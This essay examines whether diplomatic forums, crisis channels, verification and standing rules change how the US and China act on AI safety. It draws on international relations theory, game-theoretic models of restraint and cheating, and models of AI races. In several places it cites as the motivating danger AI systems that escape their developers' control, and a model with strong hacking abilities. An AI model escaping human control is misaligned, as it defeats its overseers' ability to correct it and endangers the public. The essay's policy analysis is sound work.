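# Do communication channels and standing rules make states cooperate on AI safety?

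## The question and the terms it needs

International cooperation on AI safety covers what states do together to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence: accidents, misuse, and systems that escape their developers' control. The states best placed to limit those dangers are also competing to build the systems. Proposals to address this usually involve regular talks, emergency lines between governments, inspections and agreed rules. Scholars of international relations have debated since at least the early 1980s whether such arrangements make states act more cautiously than they otherwise would. The debate, which has covered trade, arms and pollution, is not settled.

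When two governments have companies that train ever more capable AI systems, each may fear that someone, at home or abroad, will build a system that can break into banks and government databases, or one that escapes control altogether. Each could lower the risk by slowing its companies down or making them test for longer. But if each also fears that the other would use the delay to pull ahead, perhaps for good, both may carry on despite the danger.

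Both fears were evident in 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with formidable hacking abilities, had caused alarm in both Washington and Beijing and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency line for AI. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they think of AI as a winner-takes-all race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally assume any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap. This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion he describes would make sense in their situation.

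Many people who want states to cooperate on AI safety assume that the right rules and procedures would make cooperation easier. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a web guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, attributes the success of the most effective international agreements partly to robust verification and enforcement. It warns that states may be reluctant to join an AI agreement without reliable information on who is complying. When the institute compiled the guide, it found no existing AI initiative on compliance or emergency response, so the assumption rests mostly on experience from other fields.

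### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a rule about frontier AI may cover different systems from one year to the next. *Restraint* is any safety choice that requires a state to give up some benefit. Slower training, more testing and limits on what its companies may build count as restraint only if the state loses something by choosing them.

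A *forum* is a recurring meeting at which states exchange views or negotiate, such as the AI safety summits that governments have held since 2023. A *channel* is a standing line of contact between named offices, for routine notices or for crises. Governments often set up both at once. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI dialogue, which is a forum, and a channel for AI incidents. Officials can prepare for a forum for months, but a channel is useful only if someone competent answers at any hour.

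A *standing rule* is an obligation or procedure that applies to future cases without fresh negotiation, whether or not it is legally binding. An everyday example is driving on the right, which needs little enforcement because a driver who breaks the rule mostly endangers himself. A promise to limit AI training is harder to keep, because a state might gain a good deal by breaking it in secret. That is why there is interest in *verification*, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. A gas company does this when it reads the meter instead of asking the household how much gas it used.

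Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined the remaining term, *regime*, as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" around which the expectations of those involved in a given field of world politics converge. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions or prohibitions, and procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective decisions. A bakery queue has all four. People believe that first come, first served is fair; each person has a right to their place; nobody may push in; and there is an accepted way to decide who goes first when two people arrive together.

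Krasner distinguishes a regime from a one-off agreement, which lasts only as long as the interests behind it. He cites Robert Jervis's argument that the limits both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, were not a regime because they rested on short-term calculation and changed when the calculation changed. Krasner does count the protection of foreign diplomats as a regime, even though states bug embassies and give spies diplomatic cover. They do this secretly, which suggests that they still accept the principle. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the principle itself.

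By this standard, a channel or a rule can exist without a regime. A regime for AI safety would require a lot, including a shared belief about the facts. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials had found much of the American talk about loss of control "a bit abstract". If he is right, the two governments could agree to set up a phone line long before they agreed on its purpose.

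### Four routes to a different choice

Communication channels and standing rules might change what a government does in four main ways. They might give it better information about the other side, create shared expectations about what each side will do, raise the penalty for cheating, or change politics or bureaucracy at home.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) stress information most among the ways institutions can help states cooperate. A government that knows little about its rival's intentions tends to plan for the worst, so it passes up policies that would serve it better in more likely cases. If it cannot tell whether the rival has halted a dangerous training run, it will probably assume that the run continues. Reliable evidence that the run had stopped would let it take smaller precautions.

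Shared expectations matter even when nobody means to cheat. Two governments may both want a duty to report AI accidents but disagree about whether the deadline should be one day or three, or about what counts as an accident. Several answers would work, but each side prefers a different one. Keohane and Martin argue that an institution can make one answer stand out, so that everybody plans around it.

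An agreement can make cheating less worthwhile by defining a breach, making discovery more likely, or tying the agreement to something else the cheater values. Formal penalties may not be necessary. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist who studies treaty compliance, points to research on some US–Soviet arms control agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. The expectation that a dramatic violation might be punished still played an important part in getting both sides to comply.

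In the domestic route, an agreement changes a state's behaviour through people with different jobs inside it. An AI agreement might create an office whose staff have to send warnings, give a legislator a text to use in criticizing a minister, or bring safety specialists into meetings previously left to the military and trade negotiators. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes a group of theories that explain state behaviour by domestic politics and institutions in this way. He also describes theories in which states absorb a norm until it changes what they want, which would also have to happen through people inside the government.

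Anyone proposing a new arrangement should explain which route it would use. A summit may well help states know what to expect of each other, but on its own it does little to penalize cheating. A hotline can carry information, but the recipient still has to believe it.

### What "driver" has to mean

Saying that a forum or rule drives cooperation means that it causes a state to act differently from how it would have acted otherwise. Raustiala likewise describes the primary aim of treaties as producing effects on behaviour "that would not otherwise have occurred". But nobody can observe how a state would have acted without the treaty.

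This standard is demanding, but it does not require institutions to make states cooperate against their interests. Keohane and Martin claim that, with power and interests held constant, it sometimes matters whether an institution exists. Where leaders see nothing to gain from cooperation, Keohane and Martin expect neither cooperation nor the institutions that support it. But two governments that would both accept restraint and distrust each other might manage it with inspections and fail without them. The inspections would then be a driver of cooperation, even though both governments were already willing.

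Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power, doubt even this much. Keohane and Martin were replying to one of them, John Mearsheimer, who had written that institutions "have minimal influence on state behavior". Susan Strange, whose view Krasner reports, thought that such arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or national interest shifts. On that view, a treaty reflects relations between states but does not change them. Krasner takes a middle position. He argues that power and interests shape a regime, which then has some influence of its own under fairly restrictive conditions. He also notes, following Jervis, that regimes are scarce in security affairs, where states often care more about their margin over a rival than about their own gain. A race for the lead in AI appears to share this feature.

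Both camps accept that states tend to build institutions where their interests already overlap, so the record of those institutions can mislead. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she does not ask what the orchestras were playing, and an orchestra short of practice chooses easier music, such as Haydn rather than Mahler.

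States choose their treaties in much the same way, and rarely put years of work into promises they expect to break. A good record of keeping promises may therefore reflect which promises states chose to make more than any effect of making them. The *selection effect* is the error of crediting an agreement with behaviour that its members would have shown without it. This error can also arise from which states join. As Raustiala points out, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many of its members not to build nuclear weapons when they were already not building them. The same could easily happen with an AI agreement. If two governments promise that their companies will test new models before release, and the companies were going to test them anyway, the testing is no evidence that the promise worked.

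For Downs and colleagues, an agreement's *depth* is the size of the change it demands, measured against how its members would have behaved if there had been no agreement. Serious restraint on frontier AI would be deep in this sense. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements as such, but they object to treating their success as proof that deep ones would also hold without better enforcement.

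### Activity, compliance and effect

*Activity* is what people do inside an arrangement, such as meeting, signing declarations and testing the phone line. *Compliance* is a match between a state's behaviour and a rule. *Effect* is the change in behaviour that the arrangement caused. News about AI diplomacy mostly covers activity. For example, the US Treasury secretary said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a public text, outsiders can hardly check compliance, let alone effect.

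States often comply with treaties that don't change their behavior. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, which measured each country's cuts in greenhouse gases against its 1990 emissions. Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply by the time of the deal because the Soviet economy had collapsed, so it could comply without making new cuts. Raustiala gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but hardly anyone changed their behavior.

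A single verdict on whether the whaling regime "worked" would leave out a lot, because both compliance and effectiveness changed over time. Raustiala adds in a note that the Soviet Union may have caught far more than its quota and falsified the figures. According to *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper*, a history of non-compliance in the International Whaling Commission, other members had irrefutable evidence of Soviet violations but mostly did nothing, because they feared the Soviets would leave and others would follow. The violations ended only in 1972, when the Soviets accepted mutual inspection with the Japanese. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, rates the commission's effectiveness as low from 1949 to the mid-1960s and higher from then until the late 1970s.

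A rule can also have an effect while most people break it. Few drivers keep strictly to the speed limit, yet limits seem to slow traffic. Raustiala cites Montana, which replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but in the first months the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, most of them from out of state. The old limit had apparently restrained a small and rather dangerous minority. By the same reasoning, an AI limit that both sides somewhat exceeded might still make them more careful than they would be without one.

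Montana is close to a natural experiment, in which one thing changes and most others stay the same. Keohane and Martin concede that international politics almost never supplies one, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of research. Theory can show how talk or monitoring would alter a choice, and models of an AI race make the assumptions explicit, though the modeller chooses the numbers. Experiments deal best with the selection effect because the experimenter can randomly assign who may communicate and who faces a penalty, but the players are not states and the stakes are usually small. Statistical studies of treaties follow real states over long periods. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, lists selection among the weaknesses of treaty research, along with endogeneity, which arises because treaties are themselves products of the interests whose influence researchers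 want to separate out. The history of hotlines and arms inspections shows what officials did with these tools when the stakes were high, but there are only a few cases and none can be rerun for comparison. Technical tests of verification can establish whether an inspector would catch a violation, but not whether a government would let the inspector in. AI forums and the US–China channel provide the most direct evidence, but also the newest. By 4 December 2026, only ten weeks had passed since the two governments agreed to set up the channel.

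## How talk, monitoring and rules could change a state's choice: the theory

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to hold their AI companies back or let them race, without first seeing the other's decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents this situation as a game. It gives each government a number for every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that government prefers. The two games that matter most here are the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma.

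| Outcome for one government | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It races while the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented and serve only to make the reasoning exact. In both games, each government would rather see both restrain than both race. In the assurance game, a government would restrain if it could count on its rival to do the same, because it values shared safety above a lead. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race even then, because it prefers the lead.

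### When a change of belief is enough

A government in the assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma) has to guess whether its rival will show restraint or race. Let p be the probability it assigns to restraint. If the government shows restraint, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. If it races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

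A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of the other showing restraint expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent, the payoffs are 2.8 and 2.7, so it chooses restraint, although its interests haven't changed. This is the best case for a channel or a forum, because two governments willing to show restraint may still race.

Both sides need reassurance, though. If Beijing would like mutual restraint but gives Washington only a 50 per cent chance of restraining, Beijing will race, and if Washington knows this, it should race too. A spy's report that Beijing wants mutual restraint would not help Washington much, because Beijing would not know that Washington had read it. An open exchange between the two governments could do more to reassure both.

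The threshold also depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, a government would need to be 6/7 (about 86 per cent) sure that its rival would restrain too. If monitoring let a government notice the rival's race early enough to catch up somewhat, so that restraining alone was worth 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2.

### Whether to believe a promise

The easiest way to raise p would be for each government to tell the other that it intends to restrain itself. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that they can still be informative, even though anyone can lie. In its example, a firm has one demanding job and one easy job, and a new employee, Sally, knows her own ability but the firm does not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she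 has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm can learn nothing about her ability from what she says.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for promises about future conduct. A message is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do as she said. It is *self-signalling* if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two people leaving work want to eat together, the message "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests.

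A promise of restraint in the assurance game is self-committing. If the rival believes it and shows restraint, the speaker gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. But the promise is not self-signalling. A government that has decided to race gets 3 if the rival trusts it and 2 if the rival doesn't, so it would make the same promise as an honest government. Robert Aumann, a mathematician, raised this objection in 1990. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters can each chase a stag, which takes both of them, or catch rabbits alone. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets 8 if the other chases the stag and 7 if both go for rabbits, so she wants the other to chase the stag whatever she plans to do herself. Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game.

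Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but doubt the conclusion. They "suspect" that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate on hunting the stag, but they do not prove it. They draw part of their case from an analogy with two firms that could both profit by cutting output. Each firm wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own, so an invitation to collude has the same flaw as the hunter's promise. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin cite experimental evidence that there is reason to worry about such talk.

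A government that expects its rival to believe its promise does better by keeping it, so lying as Aumann describes makes sense mainly for a government that expects disbelief and is hedging. The more serious worry is that the rival may have different payoffs. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and would race regardless. Beijing would promise restraint in either case, so the promise cannot raise Washington's estimate of the chance of restraint above 50 per cent, and Washington needs 67 per cent to hold back itself. With these payoffs, promises alone are useless to any government that sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would race no matter what. Jake Sullivan's account of Chinese officials who take American proposals for traps suggests that suspicion could easily be that high. Talk would then have to come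 with something that an insincere government would be reluctant to offer, such as letting inspectors in.

Governments with partly opposed interests can still inform each other through talk, provided their messages are not too precise. Farrell and Rabin credit this result to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who published it in 1982. Suppose a country notifies its rival of an AI accident whose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To save face, the country wants the rival to believe the danger is 0.1 lower than it really is. The rival cannot trust an exact figure, since it would expect the country to understate the danger slightly, and the country would expect the rival to correct for that.

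Two grades can work if "serious" means anything above 0.7 and "minor" means the rest. The rival then takes "minor" to mean 0.35 on average and "serious" to mean 0.85. A sender whose accident scores exactly 0.7 would like the rival to believe 0.6, which is halfway between those averages, so it has no reason to prefer either label. Senders with worse accidents prefer "serious", because "minor" would understate the danger by more than they want. The wish to save face moves the boundary up from 0.5. If the sender wanted to understate accidents by 0.25 or more, the boundary would reach 1 and no accident would be reported as "serious". So a duty to report accidents may work better with broad grades than with exact measurements, as long as the governments' interests are not too far apart.

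Farrell and Rabin also point out that rational players can always end up with the listener ignoring everything and the speaker, knowing this, talking nonsense. They consider that outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Two governments that have long distrusted each other may come closer to it.

### Racing whatever the other side does

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here, defecting means racing. A government that races gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. More confidence in the rival does not help, because a government has the most to gain by racing when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

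Farrell and Rabin ask whether two people in this position could escape it by talking, and answer "Clearly not." A promise of restraint fails both of their tests, because the speaker has no incentive to keep it even if the listener believes it. They add in a note that people in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as though they were in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Governments may not share that preference.

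Two companies in this position would sign a contract and let a court enforce it. As Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states have no authority above them, so they can't guarantee that they will keep their promises. To escape the dilemma, each state must face a penalty from the other for cheating, which is possible only if the two will deal with each other again.

### Repetition and the price of cheating

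In a repeated game, the governments face the same choice again and again. The usual notation is T for the temptation payoff from racing alone (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3) and P for the punishment of mutual racing (1). The *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1, is what a point in the next round is worth today. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that this round is the last, for instance because one side expects to win the race outright.

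Let each government follow a simple rule: restrain as long as the other does, and after any breach race for good. If both keep to it, each gets R in every round, and the total is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A government that cheats gets T once and P ever after, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint holds if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ T(1 − d) + dP. Collecting the terms in d gives d(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

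d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

At d = 0.9, steady restraint is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At d = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the arrangement collapses.

Talk also has a role in the repeated game, because the governments still have to settle on following the rule. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium too, since neither government gains by restraining alone against a rival that always races. The choice between the two is therefore an assurance game. At d = 0.9, a government that follows the rule gets 30 if its rival also follows it and 9 if the rival always races, because it loses one round before it responds. A government that always races gets 14 if its rival follows the rule and 10 if the rival always races. If p is the probability that the rival follows the rule, following it is at least as good as always racing when 30p + 9(1 − p) ≥ 14p + 10(1 −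 p), or p ≥ 1/17. A government therefore needs to see only about a 6 per cent chance that its rival will follow the rule, because following it loses 1 against a rival that always races and gains 16 against one that follows it.

All this assumes that each side sees at once what the other has done. A secret training run might go unnoticed for a long time. Let the *detection lag*, the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side, be L rounds. A cheater then collects T for L rounds and P after that. The L rounds of T are worth T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d), and the rounds after discovery are worth d^L × P/(1 − d). Restraint holds if R/(1 − d) is at least the sum of the two. Multiplying by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − d^L(T − P), and therefore

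d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

When L = 1, this is the same as the earlier condition. At d = 0.9, restraint holds with a lag of six rounds, because 0.9^6 is 0.53, which is above 0.5. It fails with a lag of seven, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. If a violation took twelve rounds to detect, d would have to be at least 0.944.

A lag also makes it much riskier to try cooperating. With a lag of six rounds, a government that follows the rule against a constant racer gets 5.3 instead of 9, and the racer gets 28.7 instead of 14. To try the rule, a government must now be about 79 per cent confident that the other will follow it too, up from about 6 per cent. In this example, nearly all the damage from slow discovery occurs at lags too short to make cheating profitable. Two governments could therefore meet the formal condition for cooperation and still be too unsure of each other to begin.

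Inspectors may also have a chance of catching a violation in any given round, rather than a fixed delay. Call this chance q. Cheating for one round gains T − R, which is 2. If the other side finds out, the cheater loses R − P, also 2, in every later round. That loss starts one round later, so today it is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d), or 18 at d = 0.9. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

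T − R ≤ q × d(R − P)/(1 − d), so q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)/(d(R − P)).

A cheater who escapes detection faces the same trade-off in the next round, so if cheating for one round isn't worthwhile, cheating for many rounds isn't either. At d = 0.9, q has to be at least 2/18, or about 0.11, so an inspectorate that missed eight out of nine violations would be enough to deter cheating.

This result is encouraging only while the prize for racing alone is small. If racing alone brought 20, perhaps because a short lead would give lasting military superiority, the gain from one round of cheating would be 17, and q would have to be at least 17/18, or 0.94. Above T = 21, the gain exceeds 18, the most the cheater could lose, so even certain detection would not deter it. Deterrence would then require a smaller prize or a larger loss, because better inspection would not be enough.

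Fear of the technology might increase what a cheater stands to lose. If mutual racing were worth −10 because it could end in a shared disaster, and restraining alone were worse still, the cheater would risk losing 117 points instead of 18. Even with T at 20, a 0.15 chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating. A government's view of how dangerous the race is may therefore matter as much as the quality of the monitoring. But fear deters cheating only if the government believes that its cheating would start the dangerous race and that it would not win the race before the danger arrived.

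False alarms can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If the monitors wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of rounds, an agreement that ends for good at the first report has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds. A communication channel could help by letting a government ask about a suspicious signal, and look at any evidence the other side was willing to show, before it retaliated. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises for this to be useful.

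### What Keohane thought institutions could do

Robert Keohane, a political scientist, used this sort of reasoning to explain international institutions. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) starts from the realists' premise that states are self-interested and asks whether their pessimism about cooperation follows. He separates cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's selfish policy already suits the others, so no state has to adjust. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might conflict, and they change them to fit one another. If governments promise tests that their companies would run anyway, they are in harmony, at least on testing.

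Keohane also argued that a regime is easier to maintain than to create, so one may survive in conditions that would never have produced it. The assurance game shows how that could happen. Once both sides show restraint and expect each other to continue, small doubts don't change either side's choice. Two governments that start out racing must first raise their confidence in each other's restraint to the 2/3 threshold.

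Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, criticizes the theory of Keohane and his allies and lists four ways in which, according to that theory, rules discourage cheating. Rules make states deal with each other more often, tie separate issues together, supply information, and make each agreement easier to reach and police.

These fit the algebra fairly well. More frequent dealings shorten the rounds, so punishment arrives sooner and a cheater gains less from each breach. Information raises q or shortens L. Lower costs raise R, what the parties get from restraint. Linking the agreement to another issue adds to what a cheater would lose. Suppose a trade concession worth 1 point a round would lapse if the AI agreement did. The future loss rises from 18 to 27, and with T at 20 the necessary detection rate falls from 0.94 to 0.63. Keohane and Martin give a real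 example of linkage from the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain wanted the European Community to keep up sanctions against Argentina. Martin's research found that the institution's main effect was to link the sanctions to the members' budget contributions, which would otherwise have been unrelated.

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Keohane named four conditions that help concern for the future sustain cooperation now: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. Regular stakes look like the hardest of these to meet for AI. If both governments know that from some date the gain from cheating will be too large for any penalty to deter it, both will expect the agreement to fail then. Restraint just before that date would protect no later cooperation, so they have no reason to hold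 back then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. If they don't know the date, the prospect of such a gain acts like a lower d.

### Mearsheimer's attack and the reply

Mearsheimer agrees with the theory that cheating can be a serious barrier to cooperation, but he has two objections, and both would matter for AI. The first is that a military betrayal can defeat the victim before it can respond, which he calls "swift, decisive defection", a phrase borrowed from Charles Lipson. Tit-for-tat, in which a state answers each breach in kind, doesn't protect a state that may not survive the first breach. In the terms used above, T is enormous and there is no future in which to punish the cheater.

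He also complains that the theory leaves out states' concern for their margin over a rival, since a gap in wealth or technology can later become a military advantage. This concern can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each government might, for example, subtract from its own payoff some fraction k of what its rival gets. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4k, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. Restraint is the best answer to restraint only if 4 − 4k ≥ 3, so k can be at most 1/4. If k is a third, a government does better by racing even when it is sure its rival will hold back, so reassurance will not help.

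Mearsheimer's evidence that states think this way comes partly from technology policy among allies. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Michael Mastanduno found that concern about relative gains was an important factor in American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. If the United States worried about relative gains with Japan, an ally, it would be surprising if it didn't with China.

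Keohane and Martin reply that relative gains matter only under some conditions, and that the useful task is to identify them. They cite Duncan Snidal's result that such concerns have little effect when the absolute gains from cooperation are large or when more than two states are involved. Larger gains also help in the example here, where the governments could tolerate a k of up to 0.7 if mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4. Snidal's second condition is less reassuring, because the race for frontier AI is mainly between two countries. Keohane and Martin themselves call it obvious that institutions would not matter between two states with perfectly conflicting interests. The US and China would both suffer from a system that escaped control, so their interests do not conflict perfectly, but the case for an institution depends on how heavily each weighs that danger against its position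 relative to the other.

They also argue that an institution can ease the worry about unequal gains by revealing how the gains are divided, for example by disclosing members' military spending and capacities. This is plausible for allies, but if rivals could see clearly who was gaining more, that could just as well end the cooperation.

Keohane and Martin also ask why governments put money and reputation into institutions that, on the realist view, change nothing. They note that Mearsheimer forecast in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat, yet by 1995 it was taking in members. This is awkward for him, but it is weak evidence that institutions change what states do, because governments can spend money on an institution to please voters or to wield power over smaller members. Ronald Mitchell's work on oil pollution at sea, which they cite, is better evidence, although the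 stakes were much lower than in an AI race. Mitchell found that whether states complied depended on the nature of the rules, and that new rules about the tanks ships could use had a dramatic effect on deliberate discharges.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the balance of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating, citing Cold War arms control agreements as an example. So even on his account, an AI agreement might fail because inspection was poor. But he would deny that inspection could preserve the agreement once the balance of power had shifted.

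### Agreeing on the terms

The games so far contain only one form of mutual restraint, but in practice there are many, and they favour different sides. A cap on computing power would hurt one country more, while a ban on some military uses would hurt the other more. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. If each announces a different plan, the announcements cancel out. Rabin showed that, with enough rounds of talk, each can do at least as well as by giving in to the other's favourite plan, but the haggling can use up much of the gain.

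In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon used this difficulty to challenge the standard theory. States first have to bargain over the terms and then enforce them. A long future makes enforcement easier, as the condition on d shows, but Fearon argued that it also makes states bargain harder, because they would benefit from better terms for longer. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

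Suppose a government can accept an agreement worth 2 a round, or hold out for one round at the racing payoff of 1 in the hope of terms worth 4. If the rival does not give way, the government accepts the 2 from the next round. Holding out therefore gives up 1 point now for a chance at 2 extra points in every later round, which are worth 2d/(1 − d) today. It is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will give way exceeds (1 − d)/(2d). That threshold falls from 50 per cent at d = 0.5 to under 6 per cent at d = 0.9, when the government is more patient. Patience makes promises enforceable, but it also makes governments more willing to hold out, so two governments could spend years negotiating the terms of an AI agreement that both wanted and would have kept.

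Fearon's argument also implies that states have little reason to bargain over a deal they expect to collapse, so serious negotiations tend to take place where enforcement already looks feasible. The historical record would therefore show few violations of the resulting treaties even if their enforcement clauses had no effect.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal assumed that states deliberately shape institutions to fit the problem at hand, and conjectured which features go with which problems. Where the temptation to cheat is strong, they expected states to restrict membership, because open membership admits states that take the benefits without bearing the costs. Where cheating is tempting or the gains are uneven, they expected institutions to cover more issues, which offers more ways to compensate a loser or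 punish a cheat. They expected uncertainty about the state of the world to lead to flexible terms, such as escape clauses or dates for renegotiation, but less flexibility as membership grows and renegotiation becomes more laborious.

For frontier AI, this would favour a small agreement between the states that host the leading companies, one that also covers something other than AI and sets a date for revising the technical limits. These features can conflict. An escape clause helps when a limit goes out of date, but it also gives a cheat an excuse, and an inspector who cannot tell a breach from a permitted exception in effect has a lower q.

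If states do design institutions this way, the strictest monitoring will tend to appear where cheating is most tempting. Researchers who compare agreements may then find more violations under strict ones than under loose ones even when the monitoring works, just as more patients die in intensive care than in an ordinary ward because they are sicker to begin with.

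## Models of an AI race between states

The standard games described so far leave out much of what makes AI unusual. The first state to build a powerful enough system might gain a permanent lead. A disaster would harm the loser of the race as well as the winner, and the governments may not know who is ahead. Researchers have added these features to the games, and some of their results are evidence against the idea that sharing information makes a race safer.

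### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which can stand for states, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

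Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own level alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
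| Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut corners. If it lowers its safety level by 0.01 from full safety, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out.

When both teams can see the gap between them, the weaker team knows exactly how many precautions it must drop to overtake the leader. At e = 1 it will drop them, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can stop this only by lowering its own safety level to the size of its lead, so that the weaker team would need a safety level below zero to win. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore works at a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

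The last row is an exception to the rule that more information is worse. When μ is low, precautions affect the race more than skill does, and a weak team that knows only its own capability takes bigger risks than one that also knows its rival's. In the first row, hiding each team's capability from the other would lower the risk from 42 to 33 per cent, but halving the enmity would lower it to 23 per cent even if each team knew the other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues add in a note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. A channel that revealed capabilities but made the two sides less hostile could therefore still reduce the danger.

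The model relies heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead settles everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept almost the same choices and payoffs for two states but gave luck a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

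where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at m = 20.

In this version, when capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. They give the example of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help develop it had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

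They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when progress depends on a wide search for ideas. Frontier AI involves some of both. The more companies improve their models by applying a known recipe with more computing power, the closer the race is to the dangerous case.

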